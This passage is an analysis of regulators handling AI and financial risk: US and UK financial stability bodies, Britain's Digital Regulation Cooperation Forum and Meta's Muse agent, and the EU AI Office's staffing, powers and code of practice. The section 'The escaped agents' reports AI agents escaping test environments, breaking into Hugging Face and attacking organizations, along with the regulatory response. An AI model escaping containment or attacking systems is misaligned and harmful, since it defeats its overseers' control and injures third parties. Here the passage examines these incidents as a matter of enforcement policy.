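Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also mentioned dangers from AI, including heavy reliance on a few suppliers. But he told Congress he wanted to encourage companies to reduce risks before the council recommended more regulation (IANS, *AI emerges as new risk for US financial system*). When House Democrats raised the problem of AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, he said it could be a concern but was not a priority for financial stability (IANS, *AI emerges as new financial stability test for US*).

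One part of the March 2026 proposal would strengthen the council by letting it notify a regulator of a risk and ask for a written reply, by a set date, on what the regulator proposes to do. This would resemble comply or explain without the long formal procedure, although the council could not require a reply.

### Britain's warning about AI borrowing

In July 2026 the British committee warned that AI companies' borrowing was growing at an unprecedented pace. It also estimated that a sharp fall in AI share prices could cut British output by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). It gave a stronger warning that November in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), calling the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and saying that stress in one area was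 increasingly likely to spread to another. An example of circular financing is a chipmaker investing in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, so that trouble at either firm hurts both.

The Bank of England expected the large technology companies that build data centers to issue more than \$305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

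Most of the borrowers are American, and the committee can direct only British regulators, so it can't limit the borrowing. It can, however, make sure that British banks could survive the losses. But on the day of the November warning, the Bank set out plans to reduce capital requirements for lenders that focus more on the domestic market, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The plan floated in July would lower these banks' leverage requirements by about 0.2 percentage points on average. A bank with £500 billion of loans and other exposures would need about £1 billion less capital.

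This is less contradictory than it looks, because banks that mainly make British mortgages are not the ones lending most to data centers, and the Bank has judged the banking system resilient. But the committee has warned that several risks could happen at the same time, and a fall in AI shares that damaged the British economy would also hurt mortgage lenders.

### Industry, members and the Treasury

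Critics who allege capture can point to plenty in the US record. MetLife defeated its designation in court, and the council has not designated a company since. When it considered designating asset managers, which invest other people's money, the industry and the SEC reportedly stopped the idea early. This looks like corrosive capture, in which companies weaken or avoid regulation.

The MetLife case is weak evidence for the charge, though. MetLife won in open court, where it had to answer the government's arguments, and the council had in fact departed from its own guidance. The asset managers' case is more worrying because most of the argument took place out of public view. Even there, the SEC may have opposed designation because it thought it could regulate asset managers better than the Federal Reserve, or because it wanted to protect its jurisdiction.

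Political control explains more of what happened later. The Treasury secretary sets the council's agenda and can block any designation alone. Since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, the president can dismiss almost all the voting members at will, but not the head of the Federal Reserve. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, attended the July 2026 meeting as acting head of the consumer bureau. Mark Paoletta, the OMB lawyer who had also taken over OIRA, attended the September meeting in the same role. The Treasury's attendance lists for those two meetings include neither the insurance expert nor anyone from the research office.

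Officials' backgrounds make it harder to tell industry influence from political control. Bessent ran a hedge fund before he took office, and hedge funds are among the companies that the council could designate. Federal ethics rules require officials to sell conflicting investments or stay out of certain decisions, but they can't change how officials think. But Bessent's policy closely matches that of the first Trump administration, so any Treasury secretary this president chose might have followed it. The cuts to the research office's budget are also little evidence of capture. The largest banks fund the office, but the cuts would save them only about \$42 million a year in total, too little to be worth much lobbying.

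In Britain, the chancellor must consider whether a candidate has financial or other interests that could substantially affect the work, but the law does not bar people who come from finance. Outside members have included Richard Sharp, who spent more than 20 years at Goldman Sachs, and Martin Taylor, a former head of Barclays, as well as academics and former central bankers from abroad. Former financiers may share the industry's assumptions, but they also know how banks hide risks. Robert Jenkins, a former fund manager on the interim committee, became one of Britain's more outspoken advocates of higher bank capital. The committee had several financiers as members when it introduced the mortgage limit and the limits on bank borrowing, both of which lenders had reason to dislike.

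The British Treasury has less control over the Financial Policy Committee than the US Treasury has over the American council, but still a good deal. Its official attends without a vote, and the chancellor sends the committee a yearly letter on the government's economic policy. *Remit and Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (Osborne, 2015) asked it to seek views from industry where appropriate, as well as from academics, other regulators and the public. Sunak (2021) stressed jobs and growth. The committee is itself subject to a comply-or-explain rule, under which it must reply in writing and give reasons if it does not intend to follow a recommendation. The Treasury publishes the exchange. The law also tells the committee not to act in ways that would seriously reduce the financial sector's contribution to economic growth.

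It is hard to tell whether the looser capital rules are a result of capture. Banks were complaining that the rules were too tight when the committee began its review, and the review may reduce their requirements, which is consistent with capture. But the government had been asking for growth, and an honest committee might also conclude that rules from the years after 2008 were stricter than necessary. Outsiders can follow part of the reasoning, because the Bank must publish a record of each meeting within six weeks, including any regulator's reasons for refusing a recommendation, and the committee must estimate costs and benefits where practicable. The record need not identify who argued for what, so it would not show whether it was the former bankers on the committee who wanted the change.

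## Britain's forum of digital regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) can't give orders to anyone, unlike Britain's Financial Policy Committee, which can give binding orders to two regulators. Three regulators founded the forum in July 2020: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, which regulates communications and now online safety. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had been an observer and became a full member in April 2021, according to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*.

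The forum's four regulators have overlapping jobs. A social network that has to keep children away from pornography must satisfy Ofcom that its age checks work and the ICO that it collects no more personal data than it needs. The most reliable checks tend to collect the most data.

The heads of the member regulators take turns as chair. A chief executive, Kate Jones, runs the forum from day to day, with a core team of 16 in April 2025 and back-office support from Ofcom, according to the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). The members pay for the team, and their own staff do much of the project work. The DRCF says in its *Call for Views* on AI agents that it "is not a standalone legal entity". It can therefore convene its members but cannot make a rule, fine a company or take anyone to court, and each member still answers to Parliament for its own duties. Rijo (2026) points out in *DRCF*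 that if two members disagree, nobody at the forum can break the deadlock.

The forum has a small version of the career path that Breyer wanted. New graduates move between the four regulators and the core team, and 37 people had joined a mentoring scheme for digital skills by April 2025. Most of them are early in their careers, so it will be years before any has the standing to settle an argument between regulators.

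The forum also estimates that joint research on AI probably saved each regulator £200,000. If the four regulators split the cost equally, the research cost about £267,000 and each paid about £67,000. But each saved that much only if it would otherwise have bought the same research alone.

### Settling conflicts or describing the law

In its 2022 workplan, the DRCF promised to help "resolve potential tensions" where its members' rules meet. A joint statement resolves a tension if a regulator changes its demands, or if a company learns that it can safely do something it had thought was forbidden. A statement that only lists the laws that apply does not resolve the tension.

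The ICO and Ofcom issued a joint statement on age checks and similar questions in May 2024, but it mainly set out how they would work together. They probably cooperated more usefully on Ofcom's online safety codes. Ofcom consulted the ICO throughout the drafting, which may have removed contradictions before any company saw them. Outsiders cannot tell how many, because the regulators do not publish the drafts and comments they exchange.

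The clearest conflict between privacy and competition arose from Google's plan to block third-party cookies in its Chrome browser. These small files let advertisers follow people from one website to another. Blocking them would have protected privacy, but it could also have strengthened Google, which would have kept plenty of data about its own users while rival advertising companies lost theirs. In 2022 Google gave the CMA commitments on how it would make the change, which were binding under the CMA's own legal powers, and the ICO and CMA worked together to monitor them. Google later dropped the plan, and in October 2025 the CMA released it from the commitments. The regulators seem to have cooperated closely, but the conflict ended because Google changed its mind.

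Other joint work has mostly explained existing law. In March 2025 the ICO and CMA announced that both of their regimes allow developers to release large AI models openly or keep them closed. This was useful, but the two regulators had no dispute to settle. The ICO's advice on fraud did more by telling banks, telecom companies and online platforms that data protection law doesn't stop them from sharing personal information responsibly to prevent scams. The advice didn't change the law, but a bank that had been withholding warnings out of caution could now send them.

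### Personal AI agents

In 2026 the forum had to deal with personal AI agents, a new product that concerned most of its members at once. These programs carry out tasks for their users, such as shopping or claiming refunds. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States in September, and people downloaded it more than 10 million times. Choosing AI agents as a theme in October 2025 had helped the forum prepare.

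On October 30 the four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to these agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin summarizes it in *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). The regulators welcomed the agents but warned of fraud, misleading recommendations and unexpected sharing of personal data. They told businesses to consider how people would know when an agent was acting for them, how it would disclose commercial interests behind its recommendations, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. The question of responsibility is the hardest, and the regulators put it to businesses. A later report by the forum cites a survey in which 66 percent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 percent trusted it to place an order.

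On November 16 the regulators wrote to the chancellor and three other ministers, whose departments the government had reorganized that July. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on their joint work and on what they expected of companies. They wanted firms to talk to them early, meet the legal requirements before launch and check later product changes against the same requirements. The forum cannot make a company talk to all four regulators, and Tom Loosemore, a former government digital official, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

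Muse arrived in Britain eight days later, and the regulators responded separately:

- **Competition and consumer protection.** The CMA (2026) said that it had been talking to Meta for several weeks and that Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers.
- **Data protection.** In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO said Meta had agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting.
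- **Finance.** The FCA, without naming Meta, warned technology companies that they might need its authorization. The British version of Muse cannot see users' bank balances or investments, as the American version can, and Meta says it will connect Muse to British banks only after talking to regulators and getting any licenses it needs (Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026)).

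The regulators acted quickly, publishing their joint statement 25 days before the British launch. In *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), Loosemore puts them two–nil ahead of the government, because no senior minister or official had said how public services would treat AI agents. But the regulators could move quickly because they were applying laws they already had. A danger that no existing law covered would have needed legislation, however well the four cooperated.

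The results for coherence are less clear. The regulators coordinated their timing, the CMA and ICO wrote joint advice for consumers, and all four wanted to hear from users through a single online form. Meta still had to deal with each regulator about its own part of the law, which may be unavoidable. An update could, for example, let Muse go from sorting a household's spending to recommending loans. Meta might then be acting as a credit broker, which needs authorization from the FCA, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). If another update let Muse read the user's inbox, the ICO would want to know what happened to emails from people who had never used Muse. The FCA says it looks at what an agent does, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, but it also points out that Parliament decides which activities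 need authorization. The four regulators can therefore agree on where that legal boundary lies, but they can't change it.

### The AI and Digital Hub

From April 2024 to March 2025 the forum ran a government-funded advice service, the AI and Digital Hub. A company could apply if its product used AI or digital technology, was innovative, would benefit the public and fell under at least two of the four regulators. The advice was free, informal and not binding on the regulators. The forum published anonymous case studies so that other companies could use the answers.

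The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support*, published on October 10, 2025, gives the results:

| | AI and Digital Hub |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full answers | 9 |
| Partial help | 11 |
| Case studies published | 8 |
| Target time for an answer | 8 weeks (56 days) |
| Actual time | 93 to 169 days |
| Cost of setting up | £256,009 |
| Cost of running | £1,013,239 |

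The total cost was £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each organization helped. Divided among only the nine full answers, it comes to about £141,000 each. Both figures are higher than they would be for a permanent service, because they include setting up, an advertising campaign and an evaluation. Without the set-up costs, the average falls to about £51,000 per organization, which would still buy a lot of legal advice. A law firm can't speak for four regulators, but the hub could only partly do so because its advice was non-binding.

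Demand was also low. A marketing agency produced 3.1 million views on LinkedIn and nearly tripled web searches for the hub, yet only 30 applications came in over the year. Most were from small companies, and most were about AI. Some applicants didn't know enough about the rules to ask a useful question, and others struggled to explain why their problem involved more than one regulator.

Every answer from the hub took longer than the target, and the slowest took three times as long. OIRA spent an average of 78 days on each draft rule it reviewed in 2025. Some of the hub's delay arose because applicants had to refine their questions and some of the regulators were still writing guidance on the same subjects. More importantly, every regulator involved had to approve each answer, and they differed in how much risk they would accept and how they signed off answers. A lead regulator drafted each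 reply, and a board of directors met every two weeks to prevent delays, but no one could overrule a regulator that hesitated.

Even then the regulators did not fully agree. The DRCF acknowledges that it had yet to achieve its ambition of "fully cohesive responses", and that the answers covered only the issues on which the regulators could take a position. This is the best available evidence of how hard coordination is, because a company with a real product needs a more exact answer than a general statement gives.

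The users who spoke to the outside evaluators were positive about the hub, though some had hoped for faster answers. One user said that without it, the company would have launched in Britain without knowing which rules applied. Another company made Britain a priority market after getting the hub's advice and put more resources into expanding there. These comments came from people who got the advice free, and the evaluation had no comparison group of similar companies that went without it. The comments show that some applicants found the advice useful, but not whether it was worth £63,000 each.

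The evaluators recommended continuing the hub on a modestly larger scale. They also recommended separating simple questions from complex ones, helping applicants write their questions, using plainer language and allowing more than eight weeks where necessary. Allowing more time would help the hub meet its deadlines but would not speed up its answers.

In October 2025 the forum replaced the pilot with a Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one subject at a time and began with AI agents. The forum planned to keep some informal advice but put more weight on webinars and short joint projects. Reaching many companies at once should cost much less per company, though a company can't learn from a webinar whether its own product is legal. The forum asked for views on agents, and UK Finance, a banking trade body that represents about 300 firms, responded with *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges*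 (2025). The hub's aim was to keep industry and regulators talking, which is much easier than the pilot's aim, and the DRCF (2026) judges in its review of the first series that the hub has achieved it.

The forum is also building a "one-stop-shop" library of digital regulation, for which it received £800,000 in September 2025, according to its *News & Events* page. A good library might have helped applicants to the pilot who didn't know what to ask.

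### The Regulatory Innovation Office

The government has also tried to speed up regulators through a central office. In October 2024 it set up the Regulatory Innovation Office, then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The office took over a fund that gave regulators grants for experiments and an expert committee that had advised ministers on rules for new technologies. David Willetts, a former science minister, became its chair in March 2025. The office started with four fields: engineering biology, space, AI in health care, and drones and other autonomous vehicles.

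The office has no legal power to make a regulator approve anything. It finds out where products are stuck, pays regulators to try new methods and gets ministers' attention. Its two best-known projects are a £1.6 million program at the Food Standards Agency to learn how to assess meat grown from cells, and a £1 million grant for a scheme at the medicines regulator that lets companies test AI medical devices under supervision before approval. The funding for the food program predates the office, so the office isn't solely responsible for it.

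The number of projects funded is little evidence of whether regulators have become faster. The food agency set a more useful target of completing the safety assessments of two cell-grown products during its two-year program, which is due to end in February 2027. That target is still not ideal, because the program pays for extra scientists, who should make any regulator faster. A fair test would compare approval times in the fields the office chose with those in fields it left alone.

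The office also looks only at slow approvals. A company whose drone is waiting for approval has an obvious reason to complain. Nobody applies to have a danger regulated, so an office that collects complaints about delay will hear much less about regulators that are slow to act on warnings.

### Free advice, growth and consumers

The hub's free advice was a poor way for companies to gain influence over the regulators. Most applicants were tiny companies that came once with one question, the answers were not binding, and the case studies let competitors read much of the same advice. Still, a regulator's employee who spends a year helping applicants may begin to see the rules as they do, which is close to what Sunstein called epistemic capture. One person inside the regulators said the hub had taught them to see themselves "not just as enforcers, but as enablers".

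The pressure from ministers is stronger. In its 2024/25 report, the forum says that all its members are acting to support the government's "growth mission". The FCA has had a secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness since 2023, Ofcom has had to consider growth since 2024, and a 2025 act requires the data protection regulator to take account of innovation and competition. In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. A year later, in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), ministers Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle praised regulators for putting growth "at the heart of operations". They asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on them every year, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*.

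Parliament put most of these duties into law, so they are political control and not, by themselves, capture. But every member of the forum now faces the same pressure from ministers, so a meeting of the four is less likely to include someone who objects to that pressure.

Neither consumer groups nor companies have a seat in the forum's governance, but companies had a free advice service, while consumer groups could answer consultations such as the DRCF's *Call for Input* on consumers and AI, which closed in July 2026. The forum's own account is more favorable. It commissioned a survey of 4,000 consumers, 70 percent of whom wanted developers to do more to prevent harmful AI content. It also discussed consumers' interests at an event described in *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, where the CMA's Karen Croxson stressed that businesses remain responsible for what their agents do. But surveys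 measure what people think of problems they already know about, while a consumer organization with a seat in the forum's governance could ask why a problem was missing from the agenda.

The regulators' handling of the Muse launch is evidence against capture, since they criticized the industry in public and got concessions from one of the world's largest companies. The concessions are hard to evaluate because the CMA did not say what it had originally asked for or which of Meta's terms had changed. The ICO's monitoring depends on Meta's willingness to report on its own product. If the ICO comes to rely on those reports and can't check them, it will be exposed to information capture.

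### Whether the forum needs legal powers

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took up this question in 2021, when the forum was about a year old. It welcomed the regulators' cooperation but did not think goodwill would be enough. It recommended putting the forum into law, with an independent chair and the power to direct its members when their duties conflicted. The DRCF still described itself as non-statutory in its 2025/26 workplan.

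The hub slightly strengthens the committee's case. Someone with the power to settle disagreements could have produced faster and more consistent answers, as Freeman and Rossi's work on American agencies would suggest. No public record shows a serious deadlock among the four regulators, but they would have good reason to keep one private.

A power to direct would also let the forum make trade-offs in Parliament's place, which the committee's remedy doesn't prevent. Parliament told Ofcom to protect children and the ICO to protect personal data, without saying how much of one to give up for the other. An independent chair who ordered the ICO to accept more intrusive age checks would be making that choice. Britain's financial committee avoids much of this problem because it has one main objective, financial stability. A duty to comply or explain might suit the forum better, because if the ICO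 had to publish its reasons for rejecting a joint recommendation on age checks, Parliament could see the conflict and settle it.

Membership may matter as much as power. The forum holds quarterly meetings with 13 other regulators, including those for medicines, gambling and equality, but its workplan belongs to its four members. In the garden robot example, the ICO would be the British regulator that wanted the video deleted, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards would be the one that wanted it kept. The Office is neither a member of the forum nor one of the 13.

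## The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office can compel companies, whereas Britain's forum can only bring regulators together. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the parts of the 2024 AI Act that cover general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Regulators in the 27 member states enforce most of the rest of the Act, and the Office acts as their central coordinating body and tries to keep them consistent.

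### A regulator inside the Commission

The European Parliament's 2023 version of the Act would have made the Office an independent body. The final law gave the powers to the Commission, which runs the Office as a directorate of its digital policy department, so any fine is formally the Commission's decision. This gives the Office strong backing but little protection from political pressure, because the commissioners who approve a fine also deal with the American government over trade. The Office has to promote AI in Europe as well as police it.

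Three groups advise the AI Office, including the AI Board and the Advisory Forum. The Board has one representative from each member state and discusses how national regulators apply the law, but it cannot overrule anyone. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Board held its tenth meeting in November 2026 and approved rules for electing a chair every two years. The Advisory Forum has one co-chair from a company and one from a civil liberties group, so groups that speak for the public have a formal position they lack in Britain's forum.

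The third group, the Scientific Panel, has 60 independent experts serving two-year terms. They advise on how to test models and which ones are dangerous, and they can send the Office a formal alert. The Commission had appointed them by June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). By then, the Act's duties had applied to companies for ten months.

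### From a question to a fine

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce the dangers, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

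Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and the Office doubts it. The Office can go through four steps:

1. Request documents and test results. The company risks a fine if its answers are wrong, incomplete or misleading.
2. Test the model itself, using access that the company must provide.
3. Order the company to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
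4. Fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with sales of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Staff on short contracts

In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team 38. Earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety team had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

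The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more posts for 2027, if the budget allows. The posts are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists might attack models to find their weaknesses, or be experts in chips, auditing or biological risks. Contracts last one year at first and six years at most, and only EU citizens can apply.

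A specialist who joins in 2027 must leave by 2033, however good they have become at the job, which is nearly the opposite of the career corps Breyer wanted. The amending law the EU adopted in the same month as the job notice directs the Commission to give the Office enough "permanent personnel" with technical expertise.

Pay is also a problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written around autumn 2025, reports lightly taxed salaries of \$55,000 to \$120,000. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Hiring took months, and some applicants took other jobs while they waited. Officials also felt pressure to balance nationalities, which further narrowed the choice of candidates. At least two people left for Britain's AI Security Institute, which can pay more and hire from almost any country but has no power to regulate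 companies. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until July 2026.

The safety and compliance teams have 72 people between them. The German MEP Axel Voss has said they need at least 200. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the campaign group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two teams also write guidelines, answer complaints and help national regulators. Without those duties, they could assign about seven people to each of ten leading companies, which might be enough. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people really work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies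 with the most capable models.

### Two years without enforcement powers

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The Commission decides to create the Office |
| August 1, 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| May 2, 2025 | Legal deadline for a code of practice on general-purpose models |
| July 10, 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models begin |
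| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to amend the Act |
| July 27, 2026 | The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force |
| August 2, 2026 | The Office can investigate and fine model companies |
| December 2, 2027 | Most duties on high-risk AI systems begin, 16 months late |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products begin, a year late |

The code of practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties, came out ten weeks after its deadline. During the delay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and xAI released Grok 4. For the next year, companies had duties that the Office could not enforce. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model companies, calls the Office's supervision in that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Between August and December 2025, OpenAI alone released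 GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The comparison makes the Office look slower than it was, because the code mostly covers how a company tests and protects its models, and the same commitments apply to the next release. Speed matters more when the Office has to test a model itself. It waited months to test Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities, because of US export control orders, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Anthropic released at least six models between February and November 2025, so a test that takes months to arrange may cover a model that its developer has already replaced.

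The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It came into force six days before the first of these duties would have begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and late national authorities. The Office was not directly responsible for either, but the Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required it to publish them by February 2026, and they were still a draft at the end of July.

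The EU can act faster when politicians agree. In January 2026, people caused an outcry by using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Lawmakers added a ban on such systems to the same law, the Omnibus, and it took effect on December 2, about 11 months after the outcry. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide sales, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

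### The escaped agents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies had signed the code of practice.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them August 29. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. The AI Office took about three weeks to use its powers, compared with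 nearly three years for the US Financial Stability Oversight Council to use its main power.

The Office moved more slowly on the escapes. In October, after Virkkunen had called a meeting of the Scientific Panel, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about them. On November 6 it sent further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. More than four months after the disclosures, the Office had taken only the first of its four steps.

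It is also unclear whether the Act applies. It covers companies that put models on the EU market, but exempts research and testing before release. Four MEPs, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reports another argument, that an escape can show the company failed to assess risks properly during its internal research.

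The Commission's reading makes practical sense, since the victims suffer the same harm whether or not the attacking model was for sale. But it is hard to reconcile with the exemption, and a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros would have good reason to challenge it in court. Even if the Commission won, it could act only after an escape. The Office would still have no clear power to check a company's test environment beforehand, when a check would do the most good.

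### Relying on companies for the facts

The Office knows less about the escapes than the companies do. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had incomplete information and had sometimes learned of cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

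A regulator in this position is exposed to information capture, even if no company tries to mislead it. If the Office can only compare a company's answers with the same company's earlier reports, it will tend to see the risks as the company does. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November, campaigners, researchers and two MEPs urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. This proposal addresses information capture more directly than the others for the Office, but it depends on hiring engineers, whom the Office struggles to attract.

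### Who shaped the code

The Act states the duties of model companies in general terms, and the code of practice fills in the details, so anyone who influenced the code influenced the regulation. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part, and the chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Companies that develop AI models also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies privileged access, while most other participants had to submit their questions through an online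 tool in large meetings.

The Commission had promised an inclusive process. Meeting the companies separately was reasonable because only they knew how they tested their largest models, and even an honest drafter would have needed to talk to them. But the chairs could have let a few independent experts attend, or published detailed notes of what the companies asked for.

The most disputed change came in the third draft, which moved large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, along with other threats to fundamental rights. The second draft had treated it as a systemic risk that every signatory with an advanced model had to assess. MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen that the change was dangerous and undemocratic, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process.

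The final code partly reversed the change. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over which of these to analyze in depth.

The narrower list can be defended on legal grounds, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and a simple program can discriminate against job applicants as easily as an advanced one. The Act's rules on high-risk systems were supposed to deal with biased hiring software, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027. For now, applicants have less protection from the Act than either text provided for.

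Carpenter and Moss's conditions for capture are easier to check here than at OIRA because the drafts are public. The third draft moved in a direction companies wanted, and companies had better access to the drafters than their critics did. It is harder to show that this access caused the change. The chairs may have found the legal argument convincing, and the final text moved back toward the critics. The US government was also lobbying the Commission against the code that spring.

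Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the final code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that at least one large company found the code too demanding, but it doesn't show that the code is strict enough.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. A year later, the Omnibus gave companies a 16-month delay for most high-risk systems and no pause in the duties on general-purpose models. The delay matched part of what industry had asked for, but the standards were late, and without them companies would have had to guess how to comply. If the EU had cared only about safety, it might have kept the original date for the simplest duties and postponed the rest.

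Political pressure may affect enforcement more than lobbying does. After the Commission decided in July 2026 to fine Google €890 million under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. An unnamed EU official told AFP, in an article carried by The New Indian Express, that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. A Commission spokesperson said in the same article that the rules were "fully fit for purpose". An independent Office might find it easier to ignore a trade threat, because the commissioners who now decide whether to impose a fine would also suffer its consequences.

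### National regulators and Poland's single authority

Member states had to name the authorities that would enforce the rest of the Act by August 2, 2025. Króliński (2026) reports in *The AI Act's enforcement gap* that by early 2026 only nine of the 27 had done so and ten more were in the process. The Office cannot coordinate regulators until governments name them, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

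Most governments divide the work among existing regulators, and France planned to involve 14. Lithuania and Poland each chose a single authority, but only Poland set up a new one. The Polish government argued that there were too few AI specialists for every regulator to hire its own, and that agencies would compete for them. Króliński points out the drawback that one body has to understand health care, finance, education and policing well enough to judge the AI used in all of them.

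Poland is putting other regulators on its new commission. Its members are a chair, two deputies, the heads of the competition and telecommunications authorities, and representatives of the financial supervisor and the broadcasting council. Parliament appoints the chair. The president signed the law in July 2026, and the commission could start work in November, 15 months after the EU deadline, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026).

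The commission is less independent than its design suggests. An earlier plan gave it its own office, but the finance ministry objected to the cost. The digital ministry, which promotes AI, will provide the commission's staff and administration instead. Parliament also dropped some of the commission's powers to issue bans and orders, according to Forsal's *Nowe przepisy o sztucznej inteligencji podpisane*. Gazeta Prawna's *Ważna zmiana dla AI w Polsce. Jest podpis prezydenta* reports that the commission can still fine companies and remove illegal systems from the market.

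Under the Polish draft, a company could ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the AI Act applied to its product. This would have helped applicants to Britain's AI and Digital Hub, whose answers were not binding. By contrast, a single authority can answer in its own name, though only about the AI Act.

### Where the laws overlap

Poland's commission does not include the data protection authority, although AI systems often process personal data. The Omnibus tries to settle one conflict between AI regulation and privacy law. To check whether its hiring software discriminates against an ethnic group, a company needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law protects especially strictly. The amended Act lets companies use such data to find and correct bias when strictly necessary, but they must then delete it. Data protection authorities will still decide whether a company has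 followed the privacy rules.

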